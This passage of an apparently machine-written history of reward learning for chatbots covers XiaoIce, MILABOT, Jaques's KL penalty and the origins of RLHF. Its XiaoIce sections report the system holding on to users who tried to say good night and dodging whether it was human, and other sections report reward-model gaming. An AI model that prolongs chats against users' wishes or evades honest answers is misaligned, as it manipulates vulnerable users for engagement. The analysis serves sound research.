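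The formulation doesn't fit the aim of long-term engagement very well. Zhou and colleagues don't write out the reward, but if each turn has a reward of 1 and the process stops when the dialogue does, the return is the length of that dialogue. A program trained this way would get no reward for a user returning the next day, so it could learn to use the bland prompts that the monthly average is supposed to detect. It could learn that those prompts drive people away only if the process included later sessions.

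Zhou and colleagues say that the formulation guided XiaoIce's design, but their paper reports no reinforcement learning run. They say that the value of a single framework for building the system "remains to be proved". In their closing section, they write that the parts "could have been jointly optimized" with reinforcement learning if the team had been able to model what motivates people to converse.

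XiaoIce's developers describe their own work in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. They use "exploitation" to mean keeping what already retains users, and "exploration" to mean trying new skills and policies. NJFun explored by choosing actions at random during calls, whereas XiaoIce's developers did the exploring themselves, releasing 230 skills in four years, about one a week.

### What chose the replies

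In the deployed version of XiaoIce, the top-level policy is a set of triggers. Text goes to a module called Core Chat, and images go to the image-commenting skill. Other skills respond to keywords, commands or classifiers. If several triggers fire at once, the system chooses between them using confidence scores, preset priorities and context, and it usually lets a running skill finish. Most skills follow hand-written rules.

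Within Core Chat, the Topic Manager decides when to change the subject. It uses boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, trained on 50,000 sessions with hand-labelled topics. Signs that a change is due include a reply that adds nothing new and a user who answers only "OK" or "go on". A second model ranks possible new topics, partly by how often earlier users accepted them.

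Replies come from three places:

- a database of message-and-reply pairs, which supplies up to 400 candidates;
- a sequence-to-sequence network, which writes up to 20;
- a collection of sentences from lectures and news articles, which supplies up to 400 more.

The network learned by maximum likelihood, as Vinyals and Le's did, but it also used information about the user and XiaoIce's persona. The database began with conversations from the internet and grew to include more than 30 billion pairs from XiaoIce's own chats. By 2018, 70 per cent of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations. Filters removed pairs that were unsuitable or out of character, but Zhou and colleagues don't mention filtering pairs by whether the earlier user had kept talking.

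A ranker, again made of boosted trees, then scores the candidates on how well they fit the message, the conversation so far and the persona. The system picks at random among those above a threshold. NJFun's designers had used its random choices to estimate the value of each action, and XiaoIce's logs could have supported similar estimates for text replies on a far larger scale, but Zhou and colleagues do not report using them this way.

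If XiaoIce finds no suitable response, it uses a fallback line written by an editor. Instead of "I don't know", it may say "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?" This is friendlier, but like the bland prompt that Zhou and colleagues warn about, it adds nothing and asks the user to go on. The Topic Manager reduces this problem by treating a fallback line as a reason to change the subject.

### Judges who predicted whether the chat would go on

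The ranker learned what a good reply is from 50,000 dialogues that people had labelled by hand. The scale has three levels:

- 0: not empathetic or not very relevant, and likely to end the conversation;
- 1: acceptable and relevant, and likely to help keep the conversation going;
- 2: empathetic, in character and delightful to the user, and likely to drive the conversation.

| User's message | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 |
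|---|---|---|---|
| I have a pain in my stomach. | Exercise is good for your health. | Have you been drinking hot water? | Come and talk to me, just distract yourself. |
| I did not pass the exam. | It depends on whom you compare against. | Don't worry, try it next time. | At least you don't have to wonder if you can pass. |

These labels are a form of approval, but judges using this scale give higher ratings to replies that will keep the user talking, so the scale builds engagement into the labels. In the stomach-ache example, the one reply that might help with the pain gets a 1, and the invitation to keep chatting gets a 2.

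Zhou and colleagues don't report checking the judges' predictions against what users did, and one of their experiments suggests the predictions were poor. Three judges rated replies from the full system, and 23.1 per cent got a 0, the score for replies likely to end the conversation. If "likely" means at least an even chance, about 12 per cent of replies should have ended the conversation, and sessions should have averaged fewer than nine turns, but XiaoIce's reported average was 23. The test conversations may have been harder than usual, but users probably put up with more irrelevance than the judges expected.

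The same experiment shows why the team didn't let a neural network write all the replies. On the 0-to-2 scale, the network alone averaged 0.40, database retrieval alone averaged 0.87, and the two together averaged 1.09.

### Image comments rated from the logs

The team trained the image-commenting skill on 28 million images, each with six comments rated on the same scale. A program, rather than judges, assigned the ratings based on how many times users had followed each comment in the logs, presumably by replying to it. The comments rated 0 were paired with images at random.

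This is the clearest case in XiaoIce of a component that learned from users' behaviour. The 168 million ratings were collected without asking users anything, and they far outnumber Su's 454 questions to restaurant callers. The method was still supervised learning of single comments, and it did not model how a comment affects the rest of the chat. It also ignores why a user replied, so a comment counts as a success even if the user answered out of annoyance.

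Good comments in the training data do more than describe the picture. For a photo of a tourist pretending to prop up the Leaning Tower of Pisa, a comment that names the tower is rated 1, and an offer to help hold it up is rated 2. On a test with 5,000 highly rated comments, XiaoIce's prototype matched the reference comments more closely than four image-captioning systems did. The comparison is weak evidence because the other systems were built to describe pictures, while the test favored banter.

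### What the A/B tests measured

The XiaoIce team used CPS mainly in A/B tests, which give a new component to some users and not others. The team compared CPS and the number of active users between the groups and also asked users for explicit feedback, though Zhou and colleagues don't report what the users said. Most individual skills were too minor to affect CPS, so the team judged them by how many people used them and how often, and could retire the unpopular ones.

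| Component tested | Length of test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Topic Manager | 1 month | CPS in Core Chat up by 0.5 |
| Neural network and sentence collection, added to the database | 2 weeks | CPS in Core Chat up by 0.5 |
| Image commenting | not given | CPS doubled in chats with images |
| Empathy module | 3 months | No significant change in CPS; active users up from 0.5 to 5.1 million |

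A team that keeps the changes that raise CPS, year after year, can push a product towards longer conversations without any learning algorithm. Users' reactions then shape the system even though no program computes a reward.

The evidence for each change is weak. Zhou and colleagues give no group sizes or margins of error, and they tested the neural network for only two weeks, although they say that preventing gaming typically takes at least a month. The longer replies and new topics may have improved the conversation, but a trick that prolonged conversations without improving them could also produce a two-week gain of half a turn.

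XiaoIce's empathy module classifies the user's mood, intent and opinions, and specifies the tone of the reply. It went into the product in July 2018, and the team tested it on users of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Zhou and colleagues call it the most important feature of the sixth generation, although it didn't raise conversation turns per session (CPS), the measure they say they optimise. A reward based only on CPS would therefore not have favoured the module.

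The tenfold growth in users may not be due to the module. An A/B test should compare two groups over the same period, but the reported figures are user counts from before and after, with none for a control group. A promotion on Weibo or new users bringing their friends could have produced much of the increase. The stable CPS is also hard to interpret. Newcomers may chat less than established users, so established users' sessions might have become longer while the average stayed the same.

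### Six generations

| Generation | Launched | CPS | Active users (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 |
| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 |

The biggest rise in conversation turns per session (CPS), from 7 to 19, came with the third generation, which added images and voice and launched in Japan. Its Core Chat still retrieved replies from a database. Core Chat gained a neural network in the fifth generation and an empathy module in the sixth, and by then CPS had stopped rising.

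Zhou and colleagues explain the plateau by the growing number of task skills, such as controlling household devices, that are designed to finish quickly. On this view, holding at 23 was an achievement, and they credit the empathy module with part of it. The explanation is reasonable, but rapid user growth could also have kept the average down, and they don't report CPS separately by skill or by how long people had been using XiaoIce. Shum and colleagues present the 23 as the figure for China alone, while Zhou and colleagues give it for generations that ran in up to five countries.

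The reported user numbers are also hard to reconcile. Shum and colleagues, in a paper accepted in January 2018, report more than 100 million unique users worldwide. Zhou and colleagues report 500 million active users for the generation launched in August 2017. The larger figure could include subscriptions on every platform, and one person might subscribe on several.

### Are the comparisons like for like?

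Zhou and colleagues write that a CPS of 23 is significantly higher than the 9 turns of human conversations and the 14.6 of the latest Alexa systems. Those systems were chatbots that university teams entered in Amazon's Alexa Prize, not the ordinary Alexa assistant. They also compare XiaoIce's first generation, which had a CPS of 5, with personal assistants, which had 1 to 3. This last comparison is the least informative, since personal assistants are meant for short exchanges.

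The human figure comes from a user study that the paper mentions but doesn't describe. It isn't clear who was talking to whom, through what medium, or what counted as a session. A conversation between friends can also end for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as one of them having to work or wanting to sleep. XiaoIce is always free and answers within seconds, as one of its users remarked. If a person talks to a friend for 9 turns and to XiaoIce for 23, they may enjoy XiaoIce more, or they may have nobody else available to talk to.

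The Alexa figure is better documented but comes from a different setting. Most XiaoIce users had sought it out on a messaging app and could return to it for years, while people talking aloud to the Alexa chatbots might have been trying them once out of curiosity. Spoken and typed turns differ in length, so equal numbers of turns wouldn't mean equal time or attention.

XiaoIce's average of 23 turns per session also obscures large differences between conversations. The longest recorded one had 7,151 turns, about 311 times as many as the average session. Zhou and colleagues give no median, so a minority of very heavy users could account for much of the average. They also don't define when one session ends and the next begins, and a longer cut-off would give a higher average for the same conversations.

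### Twenty-nine hours

That longest chat took place in China and lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes, averaging one turn every 15 seconds. The records were 23 hours 43 minutes in the United States and 17 hours 7 minutes in Japan. The team checked with the users that they were people, not bots. Shum and colleagues cite these chats, along with the high CPS, as evidence of XiaoIce's value in people's daily lives.

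Zhou and colleagues also present the records as evidence of success, but they add that "for the sake of the user's health" XiaoIce now has a 30-minute timeout, which forces users to take small breaks. They don't say how long a break lasts or how often people return immediately afterward. At the pace of the longest chat, 30 minutes allows about 120 turns, so the limit hardly affects an ordinary session. It interrupts very long sessions, but the paper doesn't include the data needed to tell whether it shortens them.

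The harder problem is ordinary chats that go on a little longer than the user intended. In the conversation about Ashin, the user says in the tenth turn that he is going to bed. Zhou and colleagues explain that XiaoIce detects that he is about to leave and brings up a new topic, the song. The chat continues for nine more turns.

In another of their examples, a user exhausted from waiting for a late train says good night. XiaoIce replies that it isn't sleepy yet, but soon suggests that they both go to bed. The user says a more serious good night in the seventh turn, and XiaoIce answers that it is nearly time to say good morning. When she mentions bed again in the fourteenth turn, XiaoIce asks about something else she has just said. The chat ends after 34 turns. Shum and colleagues describe what appears to be the same conversation, which began after midnight and lasted 31 minutes, and note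 approvingly that XiaoIce asked more questions "instead of ending the chat".

The user in that example talked about her breakup and told XiaoIce she was happy it was there, and Zhou and colleagues believe she regained her confidence. But the extra turns would have raised CPS just as much if she had felt worse the next morning, so a high CPS doesn't show whether a conversation was comforting or just hard to leave.

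Zhou and colleagues raise the main risk themselves, writing that XiaoIce has a "perfect" personality that no human could have and that users might become addicted after chatting for a very long time. In response, they say users should be in control unless they are likely to harm themselves or others. If someone tries to start a long chat at two in the morning, XiaoIce can suggest going to bed. They also say it should never confuse anyone about whether it is a machine, and should help people connect with other people, not replace them.

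Their examples are hard to reconcile with those principles. In his first session, the man who later told XiaoIce about his rejection asked whether it was human, and it told him he would find out by chatting more. When he asked whether it was an AI chatbot, it answered "So what?" In session 71 it claimed that somebody had turned it down that day too. He may not have been deceived, since he plainly suspected a machine from the start. But the first reply gave him a reason to keep chatting instead of an honest answer, and such a reply would score well on the team's scale.

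Some XiaoIce users were in distress. One skill offers to comfort the user for 33 days, and XiaoIce had started it in more than 50 million sessions after detecting extremely negative feelings. Zhou and colleagues cite this as a sign of popularity but give no evidence on how those users fared, which conversation turns per session and active-user counts can't measure.

Long conversations also had commercial value. Shum and colleagues describe a chat in which Rinna, the Japanese version of XiaoIce, detected that a user was hungry. It kept talking for a few turns until the user's wishes were clear, then sent a grocery store's coupon. They report, without giving figures, that Rinna got people to buy at a much higher rate than coupon markets or advertising campaigns in Japan. They argue that a long conversation lets the chatbot recommend something only when the user needs it. These sales also give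 Microsoft a reason to want long conversations that is unrelated to the user's need for companionship.

### After Microsoft

On 13 July 2020 Microsoft announced that it would turn XiaoIce into an independent company, with Harry Shum as chairman and Di Li as chief executive, according to Synced's *Microsoft Will Divest XiaoIce as an Independent Business* (2020). Both had written about XiaoIce's design. Microsoft kept a stake in the new firm and licensed the technology to it. Microsoft said the purpose was to speed up local innovation. The move involved cutting staff by two thirds, according to Caixin's *Microsoft Spins Off ‘Sassy’ Chinese Chatbot With Harry Shum at Helm* (2020).

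In January 2024 the company announced that it had registered its own large language model with the Chinese authorities. It also launched new products, including "digital employees" and clones, which are AI copies of real people. TMTPost reported that some top internet celebrities were earning more than 100,000 yuan a month from their clones. In its interview that month, *Exclusive Interview With Xiaoice CEO Li Di*, Li conceded that chatbots were no longer what interested users most.

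## MILABOT and the ratings of Alexa users (2017)

XiaoIce's developers wrote about reinforcement learning but did not report a training run. In 2017, a group at the University of Montreal used reinforcement learning to train an open-ended chatbot, partly on ratings from members of the public who had talked to it. The group collected these ratings through the Alexa Prize, a $2.5 million competition in which university teams built chatbots for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa.

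### Twenty minutes of conversation

Amazon announced the Alexa Prize in September 2016 and selected 16 teams. The goal was to build a bot that could talk coherently and engagingly about popular topics such as sports or films for 20 minutes. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) gives Amazon's account of the first year.

From 8 May 2017, Alexa users could say "Alexa, let's chat" and Amazon's software connected them to one of 15 bots at random, without naming the team behind it. When they chose to stop, Alexa asked, "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?", and they could answer with one to five stars. So many users gave answers like "three and a half" that Amazon started accepting fractions.

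Users rated how much they wanted another conversation, so the rating is an explicit judgement of something close to engagement. Amazon sent each team its ratings every day, directed more users to the better-rated bots before the semifinals, and used the ratings to choose finalists. Like XiaoIce's A/B tests, the ratings shaped the bots even when a team used no learning algorithm.

### Choosing among 22 generators

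Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017) describe MILABOT, the Montreal group's entry, in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*. It has 22 programs that each propose a reply. Some fill in templates. One, Evibot, passes questions to an Amazon question-answering service, and several neural networks search Reddit threads, film subtitles or readers' comments on news articles for suitable lines. If a user says they have two rabbits, the proposals include a fact about what male rabbits are called, "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits", and "bye doggie".

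A few replies, such as the answer to "What is your name?", take precedence. Otherwise a policy picks one of the candidates. The problem is much like the one in the telephone systems, except that the available replies change at every turn.

The policy relies on a scoring model, a neural network that reads 1,458 features of the conversation and the candidate. To train it, the group paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate how appropriate candidate replies were, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), and collected 199,678 labels. The network predicts the probability of each label, and the candidate's score is the average label:

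score = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + 3·P(3) + 4·P(4) + 5·P(5)

The workers saw single replies and tended to overrate generic ones that would be tiresome if the bot kept using them. Serban and colleagues therefore lowered some labels by hand. For example, they changed every 5 to a 4 for four generators that mostly produce stock phrases.

On labels held out from training, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the workers' scores. The responses it chose averaged 2.63, against 2.25 for a simple hand-written rule that uses Evibot's answer when there is one and otherwise a template reply from a program called Alicebot. About 46 per cent of the model's choices were poor or very poor, partly because sometimes every candidate was bad.

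### Predicting the stars

Serban and colleagues wanted to satisfy Alexa users rather than crowd workers, so they also trained a reward model on 4,340 conversations that users had rated. At each turn, this linear regression predicts the user's rating from 23 features, such as reply length, the mood of the user's last remark and the number of turns so far. It had to predict how much a user enjoyed a chat, whereas Su's reward model for the Cambridge restaurant guide had to predict only whether a caller would report success.

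MILABOT's model for predicting user ratings was only slightly more accurate than guessing the average rating every time. On 1,085 test conversations, its mean squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the average. The rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.19.

Serban and colleagues blame the small dataset and the ratings themselves. One misunderstanding at the end can ruin the rating of an otherwise good chat. Speech recognition errors annoyed users, as did finding out that the bot couldn't play games. Ratings may also depend on the user's mood or age, or on whether several people were talking to the device at once. Many users gave no rating, so the group had to leave out their conversations, though it suspected that these users were the dissatisfied ones.

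### Five ways to train the policy

The group trained five versions of the policy, all starting from the crowd workers' labels.

- The *crowd-label policy* picks the candidate with the highest score from the scoring model, with no further training.
- The *reward-model policy* adjusts the scoring model until its scores match the ratings that the reward model predicts.
- The *ratings policy* learns from users' actual ratings by policy gradient, the method that Li and colleagues had used on subtitles.
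- The *predicted-ratings policy* uses the same method with the reward model's predictions in place of the actual ratings.
- The *simulation policy* learns from simulated conversations, with a reward based on the crowd workers' labels.

For the ratings policy, the group divided each user's rating equally among the turns. In a 20-turn conversation rated 4, each reply received 0.2, or nothing if the user's next remark was negative. The update for a reply a after a conversation history h is proportional to

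[π(a | h) / π_old(a | h)] · r · ∇ log π(a | h)

where r is the reply's share of the rating. The fraction is needed because an older policy, π_old, conducted the recorded conversations. If the new policy is twice as likely to give a reply as the old one was, that reply counts double. A full correction would multiply the fractions for all the earlier turns too, but 20 turns with a ratio of 2 would give one conversation a weight of about a million. Serban and colleagues kept only the fraction for the current turn, which makes the update steadier but biased.

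The simulation policy learns from simulated conversations to avoid relying on a few thousand ratings. The simulator assigns the user's last remark to one of 60 states, defined by the kind of remark (such as a question or a greeting), its mood, and whether it is generic. It then draws a recorded conversation that fits the state, the policy chooses a reply, and the scoring model gives the reply a reward between −2 and 2. Other networks, trained on recorded conversations, predict the next state. The group tried discount factors of up to 0.5. At 0.5, a reward five turns ahead counts for only 3 per cent of its value, so the policy could learn to look one or two turns ahead but not to plan a whole chat.

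### Three tests on Alexa users

Between 29 July and 6 August, MILABOT randomly assigned each new conversation to one of the five policies or the hand-written rule. The group counted only users' first ratings, about 200 per policy.

| Policy | Average rating | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 2.86 | 31.8 |
| Crowd-label policy | 2.80 | 34.9 |
| Reward-model policy | 2.74 | 27.8 |
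| Ratings policy | 2.86 | 37.5 |
| Predicted-ratings policy | 2.84 | 34.6 |
| Simulation policy | 3.15 | 30.3 |

Length here counts both sides' utterances. The margin of error is about 0.2 for each rating and between 5 and 12 for each length.

The simulation policy got the highest rating, and Serban and colleagues report that its lead over every other policy was significant at the 5 per cent level. They used a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance which policy will be better. With a two-tailed test, its lead over the hand-written rule is borderline, before correcting for the five comparisons.

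They tested the two most promising policies again in two further periods. The full report gives conflicting totals for the number of ratings in the first period, but *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) gives about 600 per policy, which fits the margins of error.

| Period in 2017 | Ratings per policy | Ratings policy | Simulation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
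| 29 July to 6 August | about 200 | 2.86 | 3.15 |
| 6 to 15 August | about 600 | 3.06 | 2.92 |
| 15 to 21 August | about 300 | 3.03 | 3.06 |

Neither later difference was significant. Across the three periods, weighted by number of ratings, the ratings policy averaged 3.02 and the simulation policy 3.00.

Serban and colleagues suggest that the leading policy changed because children went back to school, leaving more adults, who were less patient with the simulation policy's riskier replies. That may be true, but chance is enough to explain the change. Users' ratings of the same policy had a standard deviation of about 1.4 stars. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.3 stars, a test needs about 350 ratings for each policy, and the first test had 200.

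The group highlights the score of 3.15 from the first test, comparing it with an average of 2.92 for all teams in the semifinals. But 3.15 was the best of six results in that period, and the same policy averaged 2.92 in the next. Serban and colleagues also conclude that the two policies beat all the others, but the hand-written rule and the other three learned policies ran only in the first period, when the ratings policy did no better than the rule. They warn that results from different periods can't be compared accurately because the users change. The only evidence that reinforcement learning improved MILABOT is therefore one borderline result, for a policy whose reward came from crowd workers and not from users' ratings.

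### When the reward model made things worse

The two policies that used the reward model did no better than the ones that didn't. One of them, the reward-model policy, had the lowest rating and the shortest conversations in the test. But the difference between its rating and that of the crowd-label policy it started from is well within the margin of error, so the live test doesn't prove that the reward model did harm.

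The difference is clearer in the simulator, where the scoring model rated each reply from −2 to 2. Random choices averaged −0.87 per turn, the crowd-label policy −0.15 and the reward-model policy −0.73. Fitting the policy to predicted ratings had undone about four fifths of the improvement over random choices that it had gained from nearly 200,000 labels. The simulator is biased towards the crowd-label policy, because that policy's own scores are the reward, but a good reward model should not have led to choices almost as bad as random ones by the workers' standards.

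Small datasets can also mislead a developer about which policy is better. Before the live tests, Serban and colleagues used recorded conversations to estimate the rating each policy would get. The estimates were 2.45 for the ratings policy and 2.08 for the simulation policy. They expected the comparison to favour the ratings policy too much, because it had been trained to do well on the same estimate. The first group of live users preferred the simulation policy.

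The crowd workers' preferences also did not reliably match users' ratings. Workers clearly preferred the crowd-label policy's replies to those of the hand-written rule, but users rated the two about the same, at 2.80 and 2.86 respectively. The workers judged written replies one at a time, while users had whole spoken conversations, with speech recognition errors.

### Long conversations that users rated lower

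The ratings policy had the longest conversations in the first test, averaging 37.5 utterances, but users rated it no higher than the hand-written rule. The simulation policy had the highest rating and shorter conversations than the rule. Serban and colleagues call the ratings policy's conversations highly engaging, but noticed that its users made slightly more negative remarks than the simulation policy's users. They suggest that some people repeated questions in the hope of better answers, which makes a conversation longer and worse.

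The reward didn't encourage long conversations. The group divided each rating by the number of turns, so a reply in a long conversation received less credit than one in a short conversation with the same rating. The policy's conversations were probably longer because of the replies it chose. It used Alicebot's safe, generic lines far more than the simulation policy did, and people have little reason to leave a bot that never says anything very wrong, even if it doesn't impress them.

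Comparing the whole field gives the same result. In Amazon's figures for the semifinals, the finalists averaged 26 turns and 3.31 stars. In the first test, all six versions of MILABOT had longer conversations than that, and all six had lower ratings. (This assumes that Amazon counted turns the same way, as Serban and colleagues do.)

Ratings didn't rise steadily with conversation length within MILABOT either. Under all six policies, conversations of fewer than 10 utterances had higher average ratings than those of 10 to 19, although each average is based on only 30 to 70 ratings. The simulation policy averaged 3.46 for conversations of fewer than 10 utterances, 2.60 for 10 to 19 and 3.31 for 40 or more. One possible reason is that people who disliked the bot at once left without rating it, so the short conversations with ratings came mostly from people who were content with a quick chat.

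Ratings also varied by topic. For the two best policies in the first test, conversations that MILABOT opened by asking about animals, films or food averaged 3.17 stars, compared with 2.91 for news and politics. Serban and colleagues saw from the transcripts that many users seemed to be children. A policy trained on such ratings would learn to talk about pets, which suits people who use Alexa during the summer holidays but may not suit other users.

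### Learning from reactions instead of ratings

If users rarely give ratings and the ratings are noisy, a developer can look for signs of enjoyment in what people type. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, tried this at MIT. They put more than 40 chatbots on a website and recorded 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. From the text they then calculated several rewards:

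- how positive the user's messages were, according to a network trained to predict emojis in tweets, and whether the mood improved during the chat;
- the length of the conversation and the number of words the user typed;
- laughter, counted as the number of times "ha" appeared in the user's reply;
- how close in meaning the bot's reply was to the user's message;
- whether the bot asked a question.

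Most of these rewards measure engagement or emotion, and none requires the user to judge anything. Only the question reward depends entirely on the bot's own words.

Jaques and colleagues trained the chatbots offline, using only the recordings, because they wanted to check a bot's behaviour before the public used it. But offline training is prone to the same overestimation as NJFun's, on a larger scale. With 20,000 possible next words instead of two actions, some words that hardly appear in the recordings will have estimated values that are far too high by chance. A chatbot learning from live users would try those words, get poor reactions and lower its estimates, but one trained offline gets no such correction and bases later estimates on the mistakes.

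### The penalty on drift

Their remedy was to keep the chatbot close to the language model it started from, which had learned from film dialogue and Reddit. Let p be the original model's probability of a whole sequence of words and q the trained policy's. Training maximises

E[r] / c − KL(q ‖ p)

where E[r] is the expected reward and c sets how much the reward counts against the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they differ. For each word a in context s, this is the same as adding

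log p(a | s) − log π(a | s)

to the scaled reward, where π is the policy's probability of that word. The first term favours words that the original model considers likely. The second discourages the policy from putting all its probability on a few words, which would make it repetitive.

For a single word choice, the best policy multiplies each word's original probability by exp(r/c) and rescales. Jaques and colleagues set c to 2, so a word that earns 2 more points than the others becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to them. Ordinary Q-learning would pick that word every time. If the original model gives a nonsensical word one chance in 10,000, its probability rises to about one in 800 even when the learner wrongly estimates that it is worth 5 extra points. Developers of RLHF systems use the same kind of penalty.

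A chatbot trained without the penalty asked a question every turn and always used the maximum of 30 words and punctuation marks, because questions and long replies raised its reward. It produced lines such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the chatbots used ordinary English but became noticeably more polite and cheerful.

### Ratings from people who talked to the bots

Jaques and colleagues paid 90 crowd workers to chat with the bots for at least three turns and rate each bot from 1 to 7 for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* with 45,179 recorded pairs and 80 new raters, who had to chat for at least six turns. The table gives the total of the five ratings, which can range from 5 to 35.

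| Chatbot | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model | not reported | 16.0 |
| Q-learning without the penalty | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| Q-learning that only considers words sampled from the original model | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Q-learning with the penalty | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| A softer form of Q-learning with the penalty | 14.7 | 11.3 |

(The 2019 paper prints 11.91 for Q-learning without the penalty, but the five ratings add up to 10.92.)

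The chatbots with the penalty did significantly better than the other trained versions in both experiments, but they compared less well with the original model, before any reinforcement learning. In 2019 Jaques and colleagues mention that comparison only in a footnote, where they acknowledge that training raised users' positive reactions but not the quality ratings. In 2020 the original model scored higher than every trained version in the table, leading the best of them by 3.9 points, or about three standard errors. The softer form of Q-learning drew more positive reactions from users than any other version, including the original model, but its total rating was 4.7 points below the original model's.

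The biggest gap was in diversity, where the untrained model averaged 4.05 and the two versions with the penalty averaged 2.65 and 2.30. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the trained bots had narrowed their conversation to the few kinds of reply that people had liked in a small set of recordings. The penalty stopped the nonsense but not the repetition, because repeating a cheerful phrase adds little penalty when the original model gives it a fairly high probability. The penalty limits how far training can exploit errors in the reward, but it can't correct a reward that leaves out what people care about.

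Jaques and colleagues also asked users to click an up or down arrow next to replies they liked or disliked. Few voted often enough to provide a good training signal, and in 2020 a bot trained on the votes didn't get more upvotes than the bots trained on other rewards. The votes were more useful for checking the other signals. Upvoted replies, for example, didn't come from longer conversations than the rest. Of the eight bots trained that year on a single reward, the best-rated had learned only to avoid repeating itself, and its reward used no human reactions. Its total of 15.5 was the closest to the untrained model's 16.0.

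## What RLHF took from dialogue research

RLHF also uses the penalty that kept Jaques's chatbots close to an ordinary language model. The reference lists of the papers that developed RLHF give some idea of how much came from dialogue research.

### RLHF in three steps

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train a policy against it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3, a language model that had learned only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They worked in three steps:

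1. About 40 contractors wrote good replies to a range of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This training set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several replies from best to worst, and the team trained a reward model to predict their preferences.
3. The team trained the policy to write replies that the reward model scores highly, using about 31,000 prompts that needed no new human judgements.

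The third step used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method. For a reply y to a prompt x, training maximises

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π is the policy, π₀ is the model from the first step and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a reply ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the reply loses 0.23 points.

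The contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of GPT-3 85 per cent of the time when the two models were the same size.

### From choices to a reward

A ranking shows only which reply is better, so the developers need a formula that connects it to a numerical reward. If the reward model scores two replies r_A and r_B, the formula gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

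Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log P(the chosen reply over the rejected one), averaged over the comparisons. If the model scores reply A at 1.5 and reply B at 0.5, it gives A a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The loss is then 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B. When the judge picks B, training raises B's score and lowers A's.

Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the contractors' own replies averaged zero.

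Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had used the same formula to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs. They took it from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical method for scoring things that people compare in pairs, and likened it to the Elo ratings of chess players. Their judges compared video clips, and a clip's score was the sum of the rewards predicted for each step.

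Ranking produces many pairs with little labeling work. A contractor who ranks four replies supplies six pairs, and one who ranks nine supplies 36, so the 33,000 prompts would yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Sugiyama had derived his pairs from ratings in much the same way.

### What the reference lists contain

Christiano and colleagues cite Sugiyama's 2012 paper and El Asri's 2016 paper only once each, in a sentence that lists ten earlier works on learning from ratings or rankings. They say nothing else about either, and they don't cite Su's restaurant guide.

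"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes its algorithm as following the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, on learning from preferences in small control problems, and its way of asking for feedback as closely following a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. It describes its main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning.

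Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the method to language models at OpenAI. They cite neither Sugiyama nor El Asri, but they do cite four dialogue papers from 2016 to 2019:

- Jaques and colleagues (2019), for the penalty on drifting from the original model and as an example of reinforcement learning on human reactions;
- Yi and colleagues (2019), who learned rewards from people but used them for supervised training;
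- Hancock and colleagues (2019), who asked people what the chatbot should have said and trained on the answers;
- Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), whose film-question program had learned about as well from feedback in batches as from continuous feedback, at least in simulation.

The penalty is the best-documented borrowing, because Ziegler and colleagues say in describing their method that they follow Jaques. The formulas also match. Jaques's best policy multiplies a word's original probability by exp(r/c), and Ziegler's multiplies a whole reply's by exp(r/β). Without the penalty, Ziegler's model wrote text such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

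Even this component started outside dialogue research. Ziegler and colleagues also cite a 2017 paper by Jaques and others that used the penalty with rewards based on music theory. Jaques then applied the penalty to chatbots, two months before Ziegler's paper appeared.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) also leave out Sugiyama, El Asri and Su. They write that the earlier work on RLHF for text was "influenced by" research that used human feedback as a reward. Their examples from dialogue are Jaques, Yi and Hancock, and they also list work on translation and story generation. They cite other chatbot papers as sources on offensive replies and how to prevent them.

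El Asri's paper also appears in the reference list of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda whose first author, Jan Leike, worked on the 2017 and 2022 papers. Researchers central to RLHF therefore knew of the dialogue paper, but the citation doesn't show that it influenced their method.

### People who worked in both fields

Olivier Pietquin, who wrote his 2004 thesis on simulated callers, and Bilal Piot were among El Asri's co-authors. Christiano and colleagues thank both men for reading drafts of the 2017 paper but don't mention what either suggested. One of them may have pointed out their paper with El Asri, which would explain how it got onto the list, but this is a guess.

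Piot kept working on the subject. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) cites a 2024 paper he co-wrote on the theory of learning from human preferences.

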